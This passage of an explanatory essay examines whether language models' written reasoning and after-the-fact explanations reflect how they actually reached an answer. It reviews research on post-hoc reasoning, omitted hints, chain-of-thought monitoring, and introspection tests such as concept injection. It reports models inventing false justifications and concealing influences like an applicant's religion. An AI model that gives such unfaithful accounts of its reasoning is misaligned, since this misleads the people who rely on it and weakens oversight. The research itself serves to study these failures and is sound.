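If a model has settled on an answer before it writes its reasoning, researchers should be able to find that answer in its activations and change it. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs…*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports doing both in three model families. As a model reads the choices in a question, its activations at the end of each choice record how far it takes that choice to be correct. When the researchers altered these activations to favor a particular choice, the model made up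 reasoning to support it. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that required step-by-step mathematics.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did a similar experiment on five small models, with 1.5 billion to 9 billion weights. The models answered yes-or-no questions of four kinds: whether a statement contains an anachronism, whether some behavior is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows logically. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon, before the model had written anything. They then calculated

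*w = (average activations before a final "yes") − (average activations before a final "no")*

For each new question, they measured how closely the activations at the colon pointed in the direction *w*. They scored this method by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The score was above 0.9 in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task for the first three kinds of question, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Written reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, raising the accuracy of the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65% to 90%. The models apparently computed much of the answer to those questions as they wrote.

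To change the answer, the researchers added a multiple of *w* to the activations at one layer:

*h_new = h + αw*

A positive *α* pushes the model toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". In one sports question, a model gave a true premise and the correct answer before being pushed. After a push toward "yes", it gave the wrong answer and supported it with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model listed true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Pushing by the same amount in a random direction also changed some answers, but always fewer.

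The intervention continued the whole time the model was writing, so the experiment doesn't show that the early answer alone would have produced the false reasoning. When Cox and colleagues tried the method on a reasoning model, it seldom changed the answer. An early answer can also change later. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed no more than 20% of the answers in most cases, which suggests that the models didn't need the text. But replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers to the anachronism questions in every model.

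Reasoning written after a model has reached an answer can still be true. A chess player may see the right move at once and then correctly explain why it is good. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) warns against treating an early answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. When models had a strong initial belief, they mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when the belief was weak.

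### The case against treating it as an explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude that written reasoning does not by itself explain a model's answer, and they set four conditions it would have to meet to do so. Suppose a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

The first condition for faithful reasoning is that each step matters, so that changing it would change the answer. The second is that the answer comes from the steps. If the prompt contained the false statement "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" and the model copied 32 without saying so, the steps would look much the same, but the answer would have come from the prompt. The third is completeness, which means the reasoning includes every important cause of the answer. The fourth is soundness, which means the reasoning follows the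 proper standards, such as those of logic. Soundness fits poorly with the others because an accurate account of bad reasoning is faithful but unsound. Barez and colleagues admit that soundness is not a strict requirement.

Models sometimes fail to meet these conditions even when they get the right answer. A model may write that the third side is 16 cm and then use 13 in the final sum without comment. The written steps would give 33, so the model must have got the correct answer, 30, from a calculation it didn't write down.

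Barez and colleagues think such gaps come partly from the design of language models. A single pass carries out many calculations in parallel, but text has to present things one at a time. A model may also reach the same result by several routes at once, such as recalling that 12 × 12 is 144 while calculating the square root of 144, and then write down only one. This is a good reason to expect written reasoning to be incomplete, but it doesn't show that the reasoning will be wrong or will omit the causes that matter most.

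Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test mistakes incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. They tested three small models, which failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. If the models had only left it out in summarizing, the researchers argue, they should sometimes mention it when given more attempts. With 16 attempts per question, Gemma 3 4B mentioned a professor's suggestion at least once in close to 90% of cases, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made almost no difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or was a mark beside the suggested answer.

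The 90% sounds more reassuring than it is. If a model mentions the hint with probability *p* in each attempt, the chance of at least one mention in *k* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

If each attempt has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts mentions it is 89%. This shows that the model can mention the hint, but a recruiter usually reads only one piece of reasoning.

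The more important finding is that even when the reasoning omitted the hint, part of the hint's effect on the answer passed through the reasoning. The hint changed what the model wrote, and that text then changed the answer. But this is little help to a rejected applicant. In the loan example from *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the applicant's religion may have changed how the model described the debt, and that description may then have led to the rejection. The reasoning would then have helped cause the decision while omitting the applicant's religion, which made the difference.

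One might also object that the standard is unfair because people omit their real reasons too. Barez and colleagues reply that in important matters, people can be cross-examined and their accounts checked against documents, whereas users often accept a model's reasoning without checking it. They add that researchers can examine a model's activations but can't examine a person's thoughts in the same way. Both points support checking a model's reasoning, though neither shows that people's accounts are more accurate.

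Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on written reasoning, using excerpts from each. About 22% built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning reflects the model's computation. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did. Barez and colleagues want anyone who presents written reasoning as an explanation to test it first, but they aren't asking people to stop using it.

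### When a model needs its reasoning

A hint such as a professor's opinion is simple enough for a model to use in a single pass, without writing about it. If using a hint took several steps, the model would have to do some of them in the text, where a reader could see them. Models should therefore omit a hint most often when they can use it without written reasoning.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025) tests this reply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first repeated Anthropic's hint test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same results. It then replaced the multiple-choice questions with math problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, and wrote 131 clues to the answers. One clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056, which a model can hardly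 work out without writing something down.

METR measured the difficulty of each clue by how much probability the model gave to the clue's answer when it couldn't write out reasoning. A probability of 1% or less meant the model needed written reasoning to use the clue. The three clues METR took from Anthropic's test were so easy that every model could use them in a single pass.

METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, and the model plausibly failed both to show the main steps and to mention the clue in only three. This strongly supports the reply, but METR's standard is relaxed. A model passes if it writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7, as long as the clue called for those steps. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue itself, they were not reliably faithful even with complex clues, so a model that has to write out its steps may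 still not say where they came from.

Written reasoning is sometimes enough to show whether a model used a clue. METR had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, without seeing the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that hadn't. It did nearly as well on easy clues that the models often failed to mention. But a correct answer to a very hard problem stands out when no real derivation leads to it, while a rejected job application doesn't, because the model can nearly always find a respectable reason for it. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, which they otherwise tended to ignore.

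The benefit was smaller in a test of everyday choices such as booking a flight. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) hid an influence in a chain of facts that the model had to piece together, and a monitor's detection rate rose from 12% to only 51% (*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*).

How much a model needs its reasoning also depends on the model. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues found in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* that, on questions of common sense and analysis, models trained to imitate another model's reasoning relied heavily on what they wrote. Other reasoning models often wrote their reasoning after they had in effect decided on an answer. As models improve, they may also need written reasoning for fewer tasks. More generally, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several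 properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to OpenAI's report on its Astra model, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning revealed about theirs.

A model doesn't need several steps to notice a name or a religion, so the need to write out steps does little to ensure that its reasoning about hiring and lending mentions them. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where changing it had reversed the decision. The same team found that QwQ-32B was 4 percentage points more likely to select an applicant for an interview if their Spanish was better, usually without giving this as a reason. The other six models cited language skills often enough that the researchers did not count them as a hidden influence.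 Spanish is no harder for those models to take into account, so the difference must lie in what each model tends to write down.

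## How a model explains an answer it has already given

After the warehouse model answers "no", the recruiter types "Why did you reject this candidate?" The screening software adds this question to the end of the conversation and gives the model the whole text: the posting, the profile, the instruction, the "no" and the question. In the next passes, the model predicts what text should follow a rejection and a request for reasons, rather than judging the application again.

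How good the explanation can be depends on whether these passes can use anything besides the words of the conversation, such as a trace of the computation that produced the "no".

### The no-memory argument

In an online discussion in 2023, one participant argued that a chatbot keeps no record of how it produced an answer. The participant pointed to the interface that developers use to connect their programs to ChatGPT. It stores no conversation between requests, so a program has to resend all the earlier messages each time, and these contain only words. On this view, when someone asks a chatbot for its reasons, it writes what a person might plausibly say, which can match the real process only by coincidence. The participant wanted chatbots to reply that they don't remember.

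Even if the chatbot has no memory, a correct explanation need not be a coincidence. The observers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment had never seen an applicant's file, yet they correctly guessed that good grades would raise ratings of intelligence. A model trained on a lot of text about hiring could likewise be right about its own decisions whenever the usual reason was also the real one.

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's explanation of its own output doesn't describe the mechanism that produced that output. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and picks one likely token after another, as it did for the original output. To describe the mechanism behind that output, the model would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations involved in producing it. If it can't access these while writing the explanation,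 the explanation can't reflect them. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may change the answer, but in Sarkar's view the explanation still isn't grounded in the mechanism.

Sarkar is right that a model can't look up which training documents led it to reject applicants like this one, and that it can't read its weights as if they were text. But the conclusion depends on a condition that mostly doesn't hold for activations.

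### What the earlier positions keep

A standard language model reads in one direction. Attention at any position can draw on that position and the ones before it, but never on later ones. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…*, sets out how the design enforces this. Before the model turns its attention scores into weights, it adds a mask:

*M_ij = 0 if j ≤ i, and −∞ if j > i*

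*A_ij = exp(s_ij + M_ij) / Σ_p exp(s_ip + M_ip)*

Here *s_ij* is the raw score that position *i* gives to position *j*, and *A_ij* is the resulting weight. Since *e* to the power of −∞ is 0, every later position gets a weight of zero.

Adding text to the end of a conversation therefore can't change the activations at earlier positions. Before the first layer, a token's activations depend only on the token and its position. The first layer combines them with the activations of earlier tokens, which haven't changed either, so it produces the same output as before. Each later layer then receives the same input as before and also produces the same output.

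Software uses this property to save work. From the activations at each position, the model computes two sets of numbers for attention to use. Keys help determine how much weight the position gets, and values carry the information it passes on. The software usually stores both in a key-value cache instead of computing them again for every new token. The cache may still exist when the recruiter asks "why?" If it doesn't, the model computes the same numbers again from the same text, apart from small rounding differences. This step is missing from the 2023 argument. Only words pass through the interface, but the model can recompute the earlier activations from them.

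Suppose a model has four layers and the screening prompt ends in a colon. The "no" comes from the pass at the colon. The explanation begins at the question mark that ends the recruiter's question. At every layer, attention reads what the layer below produced at earlier positions, so the results from the colon become available one layer higher at the question mark:

| Result at the colon (invented) | Produced by | First layer that can read it at the question mark | Layers left, including that one |
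|---|---|---|---|
| The posting asks for inventory software | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | 3 |
| The profile doesn't list any | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | 2 |
| Leaning toward "no" | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | 1 |
| Final activations behind the token scores | Layer 4 | None | 0 |

Information can also travel through the positions in between. Layer 2 at the word "candidate" might pick up the first result from the colon, and layer 3 at the question mark might then read it from "candidate". In a larger model, a result that has to move up 20 layers and along 10 positions has about 30 million possible routes, though the model may use none of them to explain its answer.

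Later positions can't read what the last layer computed at the colon, because each layer reads only results from the layer below and no layer sits above the last. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) identified this limit in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* and built a version of the transformer without it, in which even the lowest layer can read the highest-level results from earlier positions. In a standard model with 61 layers, losing the top layer's results may not matter much, but later positions can also read the results from just below it only near the top. Whatever layer 55 worked out at the colon becomes readable at layer 56, which leaves six layers to turn it into a reason.

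The activations also contain no record of the random draw, because the software drew the token outside the model. The activations at the colon do contain most of what set the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

### Objections from the 2023 discussion

Another participant in the discussion had suggested that a model reconstructs its earlier thoughts whenever it processes the conversation again. The objections that followed were mostly wrong about how attention works.

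A token keeps its place when new text comes after it, so the objection that the tokens' positions would be different the second time holds only if the conversation outgrows the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. In Pakniyat's description, the software then keeps only the most recent tokens (1,024 for the small version of GPT-2), and these move to new positions and lose part of the text before them. Something similar happens if the software deletes the model's hidden reasoning before sending the conversation back, because the activations at the "no" would then come from a text without that reasoning.

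Another objection was that the model would interpret its earlier words in light of later ones, as people do when they reread an essay whose ending they know. The attention mask prevents this.

To use its earlier thinking, the model doesn't have to repeat the original computation at the question mark, because the intermediate results are still at the colon and each layer can read them from there. The top layer's result is unavailable, as the same critic pointed out, but that doesn't mean the model has to squeeze the whole computation into the layers below it. A request to explain the explanation doesn't cause the endless regress the critic suggested, because the new explanation adds positions at the end and leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

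The proponent of the no-memory argument replied with a better point, that the model also makes deductions about text it didn't write. If the recruiter had typed the "no" in the model's place, the activations at both the colon and the "no" would be the same. But those at the colon might lean toward "yes", and a model could in principle notice this mismatch and tell that the word wasn't its own choice.

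The author also asked why a model would use any of this, since its training doesn't reward accurate explanations over human-sounding ones. The mask and the cache don't explain why it would.

### Whether models use what is there

Models use information from stored activations that the words alone don't provide. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes models that divide their reasoning into blocks and write a summary after each one. When generating later tokens, the model can attend to the summary but not the block. However, it computed the summary's stored activations, called keys and values, while it could still attend to the block. When the researchers discarded these activations and had the model recompute them with the block hidden, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, even though the words of the summary were identical.

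These models were continuing a piece of reasoning, which is a more familiar task than describing one. Tests that ask models directly about their activations have had mixed results. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted a concept in the cached part of a conversation and found that the model's answer to a later question could reveal it under some prompts. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight models about changes to their activations, and they did no better than chance.

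Anthropic researchers traced much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 to get 95. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two paths that ran in parallel inside the model. One estimated that the sum was somewhere near 92. The other worked out that the last digit was 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

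When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used this method. They also traced the answer in the same conversation that contained the explanation and found the same two paths.

The explanation is partly right, since one path did combine the 6 and the 9, but it leaves out the estimate and adds a carrying step that probably never happened. The carrying can't be ruled out because, as Anthropic acknowledges, its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. Other models don't seem to add by the school method either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the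 models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which works roughly like turning a hand around a dial. On a dial with ten hours, a hand that starts at 6 and moves forward 9 hours stops at 5.

Anthropic suggests that the model's explanation of addition doesn't match its method because it learned to explain and to add in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had to learn to add without such guidance, so it developed its own method. When the model said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, its answer was no better informed than an outsider's guess about how someone else had done the sum.

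Most of the activations from both paths were still available at the earlier position, so one false explanation can't show that the model had no access to its method. The model either didn't use those activations or couldn't describe them.

### What a model can put into words

A later Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), gives some idea of which activations can become words. Its experiments use word directions from the Jacobian lens. In the simplest one, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" stood out in the lens readout just before the model answered. When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model said it had thought of rugby.

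But the model's full representation of soccer is much larger than one word direction. To capture it, the researchers recorded the activations just before the model answered the prompt "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They did the same for many concepts and split each result into two parts:

*concept = (combination of 16 word directions) + (everything else)*

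The word directions accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in a typical concept. The researchers then repeated the swap with each part separately, scaled to the same size, and counted how often the new concept reached the model's five most likely answers:

| What the researchers swapped | Share of variance | Trials in which the new concept reached the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Word-direction part of the concept | 6–7% | 59% |
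| Everything else | About 93% | 5% |
| The single word's own direction | Does not apply | 88% |

Even the 5% depended on the word directions. When the researchers held those directions at their original values, so that the new concept couldn't enter them in a later layer, the larger part had no effect.

Some of this difference follows from the method, because the lens finds directions that tend to produce words, so the remainder should produce fewer. But the remainder did not affect the answer in this test, even though it contained most of the model's information about the concept and could have acted by a route that the lens misses.

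On multi-step questions, models apparently reason mainly with the smaller part, which is the part they can report. Reasoning mainly with the larger part would be a serious problem for explanations. In 90 questions with an unspoken middle step, such as identifying a country before naming its capital, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of that step in the same way. Swapping the word-direction part changed the final answer to the one that fit the new step in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when they held the relevant word directions fixed. So if the warehouse model reached its "no" by way of "no inventory experience", it has a fair chance of being able to report that.

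With a practiced judgment, however, a model can accurately report a label in its word directions that doesn't control the judgment. In the experiment with Spanish passages, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed which author the model named but not the language in which it continued the text. When the researchers asked what language the passage was in after the swap, the model answered "French" on essentially every trial across eight passages. It could still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

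The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, including those where swapping it made no difference. Finding a reason among a model's reportable activations therefore doesn't show that the reason caused the decision.

Some newer models combine attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running state through the text. Such a model can also report an instruction correctly without following it. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested these models with the instruction to answer only in French. When the researchers kept the attention cache but not the running state, a model correctly named French as the requested language but answered a greeting with "Hello!" When they kept only the running state, its output was "Bonjour!"

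The timing of the question also matters. Before showing Sonnet 4.5 a passage, Gurnee and colleagues asked it either to predict the next word or to name a grammatical property of the text, such as its tense. The model used the right tense when it only had to predict, but the word "past" appeared in the readout only when it had to name the tense, and it appeared while the model was still reading. A recruiter who asks "why?" afterward can't produce this effect, because the mask keeps the question from changing anything at the earlier positions. If the model used some feature of the profile without putting it into reportable form, the later passes would have to convert it. Mentioning in the original prompt that a request for reasons will follow might make the explanation better informed, but it might also change the decision.

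### When a known cause goes unmentioned

Suppose the applicant's name tipped the decision, but the explanation mentions only inventory software. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, argues that the transcript can't show that the passes that produced the explanation had no access to the name's effect. The same text could result whether the model made no use of the name when computing the explanation or the name influenced its choice of words without being mentioned.

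Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to 2,116 multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, this raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then had to complete a sentence explaining their choice. Qwen3-8B attributed the answer to the expert in 6.4% of its explanations, and the other two did so in less than 2%. The sentence about the expert was still in the conversation, so the models had access to it when they explained their choices.

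Eftekharizadeh then intervened on the activations. In one test, copying activations from the pass that produced the answer into the pass that began the explanation moved the explanation's token probabilities by 0.194 on the scale used. Copying activations from a version in which the expert had named a different option moved them by 0.189. Almost any activations copied from another pass would apparently have had the same effect, whichever option they represented, so the first result doesn't show that the explanation draws on the earlier decision.

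A more precise test targeted the position that had produced the answer, which corresponds to the colon in the four-layer example. From the activations there, Eftekharizadeh could recover which option the expert had named almost perfectly. The next step was to erase that information and measure how far the start of the explanation moved, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the expert's choice in the text:

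*specific effect = Δ(erasing the real direction) − Δ(erasing a control direction)*

Eftekharizadeh made the control direction with the same procedure but scrambled the labels for which option the expert had named. The largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was 0.0028, and the control reproduced 61% to 76% of it. That leaves a specific effect of about 0.001, or a tenth of a percent of the effect of changing the text. A fourth, even smaller model passed a related test, but the real edit in that test was about three to twelve times as large as the control edits, which could explain the result.

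Eftekharizadeh concludes only that access to the cause is "not established". That caution is right, since each edit changed a single direction at a single position. The edits also left the expert's sentence unchanged, so the explanation could have drawn on it directly without going through the earlier decision. For the same reason, an explanation that did mention the expert wouldn't prove that the model had retained any information about how it decided, because the mention could have come directly from the prompt.

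If the cause of an answer plays no part in how the model computes its explanation, rewording the question is unlikely to reveal that cause. If the cause does play a part but the explanation omits it, a better prompt or some training might get the model to name it.

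## Whether models can report their own internal states

Better prompts or training can improve a model's explanations only if the model can accurately describe its own activations. Conversation alone can't show whether it can, because language models learn from many written descriptions of people's own thoughts and can produce a convincing description whether or not it matches anything inside them. To check a report, researchers need to know the model's internal state, and the surest way to know it is to set it themselves.

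### What a test has to show

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspective awareness. Two of them are that a model's report must be accurate and that it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that describes itself as a transformer is right, but it fails the second condition because it learned this in training and would write the same thing whatever its activations contained.

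A model's report must also depend on its internal state directly, not through text the model has already written. A model that has written three paragraphs about bridges may report that it is preoccupied with bridges, but any reader could infer the same from the text.

Lindsey's last condition is that the model must register that it has a thought before it puts the thought into words. This is harder to test. If researchers push a model toward the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may write "I am thinking about" and then "love" only because "love" has become the most likely next word. The soccer experiment, in which swapping one word direction made Claude name rugby instead, doesn't meet this condition because the swap could have changed the word directly. Lindsey claims only indirect evidence that models meet it.

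In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) set a less demanding standard. They count a report as introspection if it is accurate and the state it describes helped cause it. Their example uses temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. If a model correctly infers from its own wild writing that its temperature is high, its report counts as introspection.

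Song and colleagues (2025) reject this in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, because a second model could read the same text and infer the temperature equally well. They require the report to be more reliable than any an outsider could produce with the same amount of computing or less. This definition is close to the observer test Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people, and it is the more useful one here. If an outsider could explain the warehouse model's "no" just as accurately, the recruiter would gain nothing by asking that model in particular.

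### Planting a concept

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested Claude models by a method called concept injection, which Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares to neurosurgery. For the concept "bread", it works like this:

1. Derive a pattern for bread at one layer, as in the soccer experiment, by subtracting the average activations for many other words from those for "Tell me about bread".
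2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on some trials but not others.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before this question until the end of the answer, add the pattern to the activations.

The addition works like the push toward "yes" or "no" in the experiment by Cox and colleagues, and the researcher can again vary its strength.

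Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the answer was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. A model with a 3% false-alarm rate would have only about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 100 trials, so the real rate is probably below 3%.

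Claude's "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected concept is more impressive than its ability to name the concept. Injecting a pattern for bread makes a model more likely to write about bread, but has no obvious tendency to make it claim that someone has tampered with it. Lindsey tested two ways this might happen. Injections didn't make Claude wrongly answer "yes" to unrelated questions, as they should have if they simply made it more agreeable. Claude might also have said "yes" to get an opening to write about the injected concept, so another version of the prompt gave it the same opening after a "no" by telling it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The success rate was still 18%.

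Most trials failed, though. After an injection of "ocean", Claude denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed, so the concept was affecting its answer even as it reported no influence. Stronger injections made Claude ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. Even in successful trials, researchers can check only whether Claude detected the injection and named the concept correctly. Claude also described injected thoughts as "overly intense" or as standing out unnaturally, and Lindsey warns that such details may be made up.

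The explanation in the prompt also helped. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept. A recruiter's ordinary "why?" gives a model even less indication that it should check its activations.

### Words the model did not choose

Lindsey also tested whether Claude can detect a word in its reply that it didn't generate. Lindsey asked Claude to read a sentence and reply with the first word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether Claude had meant to say that, it typically answered that the word was an accident.

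Lindsey next added the pattern for "bread" to the activations at the original sentence, before the forced reply. Claude became less likely to disown the word, although the text of the conversation was the same. Adding the pattern after the reply had no similar effect. Claude's answer therefore depended partly on its activations from before the reply. A true after-the-fact explanation would need this kind of access to earlier activations.

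In this case, however, the access produced a false report. Claude had not chosen "bread", but it claimed it had and invented a reason why the word had come to mind. The people who explained their choice of the wrong photograph did much the same, though they were misled by the photograph in front of them, while Claude was misled by a change to its activations.

A more modest interpretation of the result is that the planted pattern may have made "bread" seem to fit the sentence, and Claude judged the fit without consulting anything like an intention. Lindsey confirmed that Claude could still copy the sentence correctly, so the injection hadn't overwritten the text, but this doesn't rule out the more modest interpretation. The test worked best at a layer just over halfway through the model, whereas the earlier one worked best two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey takes this as a sign that several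 separate mechanisms are involved, so success at one kind of report may not predict success at another.

### How much the wording matters

Outsiders can't inject patterns into Claude's activations, because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used an open model with 32 billion weights, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a pattern representing a concept and removed it before questioning the model, so the model could detect the concept only through what remained in the stored activations.

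When the researchers asked about an injected thought without further explanation, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. These probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9% when they added a document to the prompt that explained how later tokens can draw on earlier activations and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The average accuracy was then about 70% (39.9% with an injection and 99.2% without one), where chance is 50%.

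Other results from the same study make it unlikely that the document about introspection helped by teaching the model how to introspect. When the researchers told the model, falsely, that they had altered its weights, the document worked at least as well. When they asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy was 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text of the same length. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

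The document may instead have countered the model's tendency to deny having internal states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens and found that after an injection the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found something similar in Gemma 3 27B. When they removed the activation patterns that lead the model to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Developers train models to be careful about what they claim, and that training may also teach them to deny having internal states to report.

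A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has nothing to report. A single "yes" is also hard to interpret if a page of filler can change the answer this much.

### Noticing something without knowing what

A model may detect that a concept was injected without being able to identify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in the 30 to 50 trials without one. At the best layer, Qwen detected 54% of the injections and Llama 32%, counting only coherent answers. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 14% of answers at any layer, and Llama in at most 13%.

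The wrong guesses had little to do with the concepts the researchers had injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. The guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, injecting "justice" should at least lead to guesses like "law".

Lederman and Mahowald also tried to separate detecting an injected concept from naming it. In Lindsey's setup, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok" before the trial begins. When they replaced this "Ok" with the concept itself, such as "Bread", naming improved by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11. When they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, correct naming fell sharply. The correct names in the original experiment may come from the injected pattern's ordinary effect of making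 the model more likely to write the planted word.

The paper compares this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a person gets a real signal that something has happened and then makes a plausible guess about what it was. If the comparison holds, a model's explanations of its decisions are less reliable, because an explanation has to name the cause and the model would be guessing at it.

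Other evidence suggests that a model can identify a concept planted in its activations. After removing the planted pattern, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had their model choose the concept by number from a shuffled list of nine, so a tendency to write the planted word couldn't produce the right answer. Under the best prompt, the answer read from a late layer was correct 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that this may show only that the planted concept persists in the activations, not that the model recognizes it as planted, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point.

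Detection was also less specific than the headline figures suggest. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a *different* model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where that problem was small, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that there is a real effect at some layers, because Qwen detected injections correctly more often than it made these false claims. However, a LessWrong post, *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b*, searched a range of layers and strengths in one of the same two models and found no case that met Lindsey's full conditions.

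### Reading the input instead

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) examines two kinds of experiment and finds a different flaw in each. In the first kind, researchers use a measurement of a model's activations to sort texts into groups, then show the model some labeled examples and ask it to label new ones. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) did this with short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her. Llama 3.1 8B could often predict the labels, which seemed to show that it could monitor the activations behind them.

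But a model computes its activations from the text, so the text may be enough to predict the labels. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent each token before the model's first layer. The classifiers did at least as well as the model. The researchers also scrambled the ethical labels before using them to define a direction in the activations, so that the direction no longer matched anything meaningful in the text. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common label.

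They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which a model knows one fact and the prompt states another, for example that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to say which of three levels of strength each belief had in its own activations. The classifiers saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and no prompt at all:

| Model and belief | Accuracy of the model's reports | Accuracy of a classifier that saw two names |
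|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, known fact | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, contradicting claim | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, known fact | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, contradicting claim | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers serve the same purpose as the observers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment. Their success means that the models' scores are not evidence that the models can access their own activations, though it doesn't prove that they can't. Ferrara built the same kind of control into the injection test by comparing each model's reports with those of an observer that sees only the visible text.

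### Anomalies and introspection

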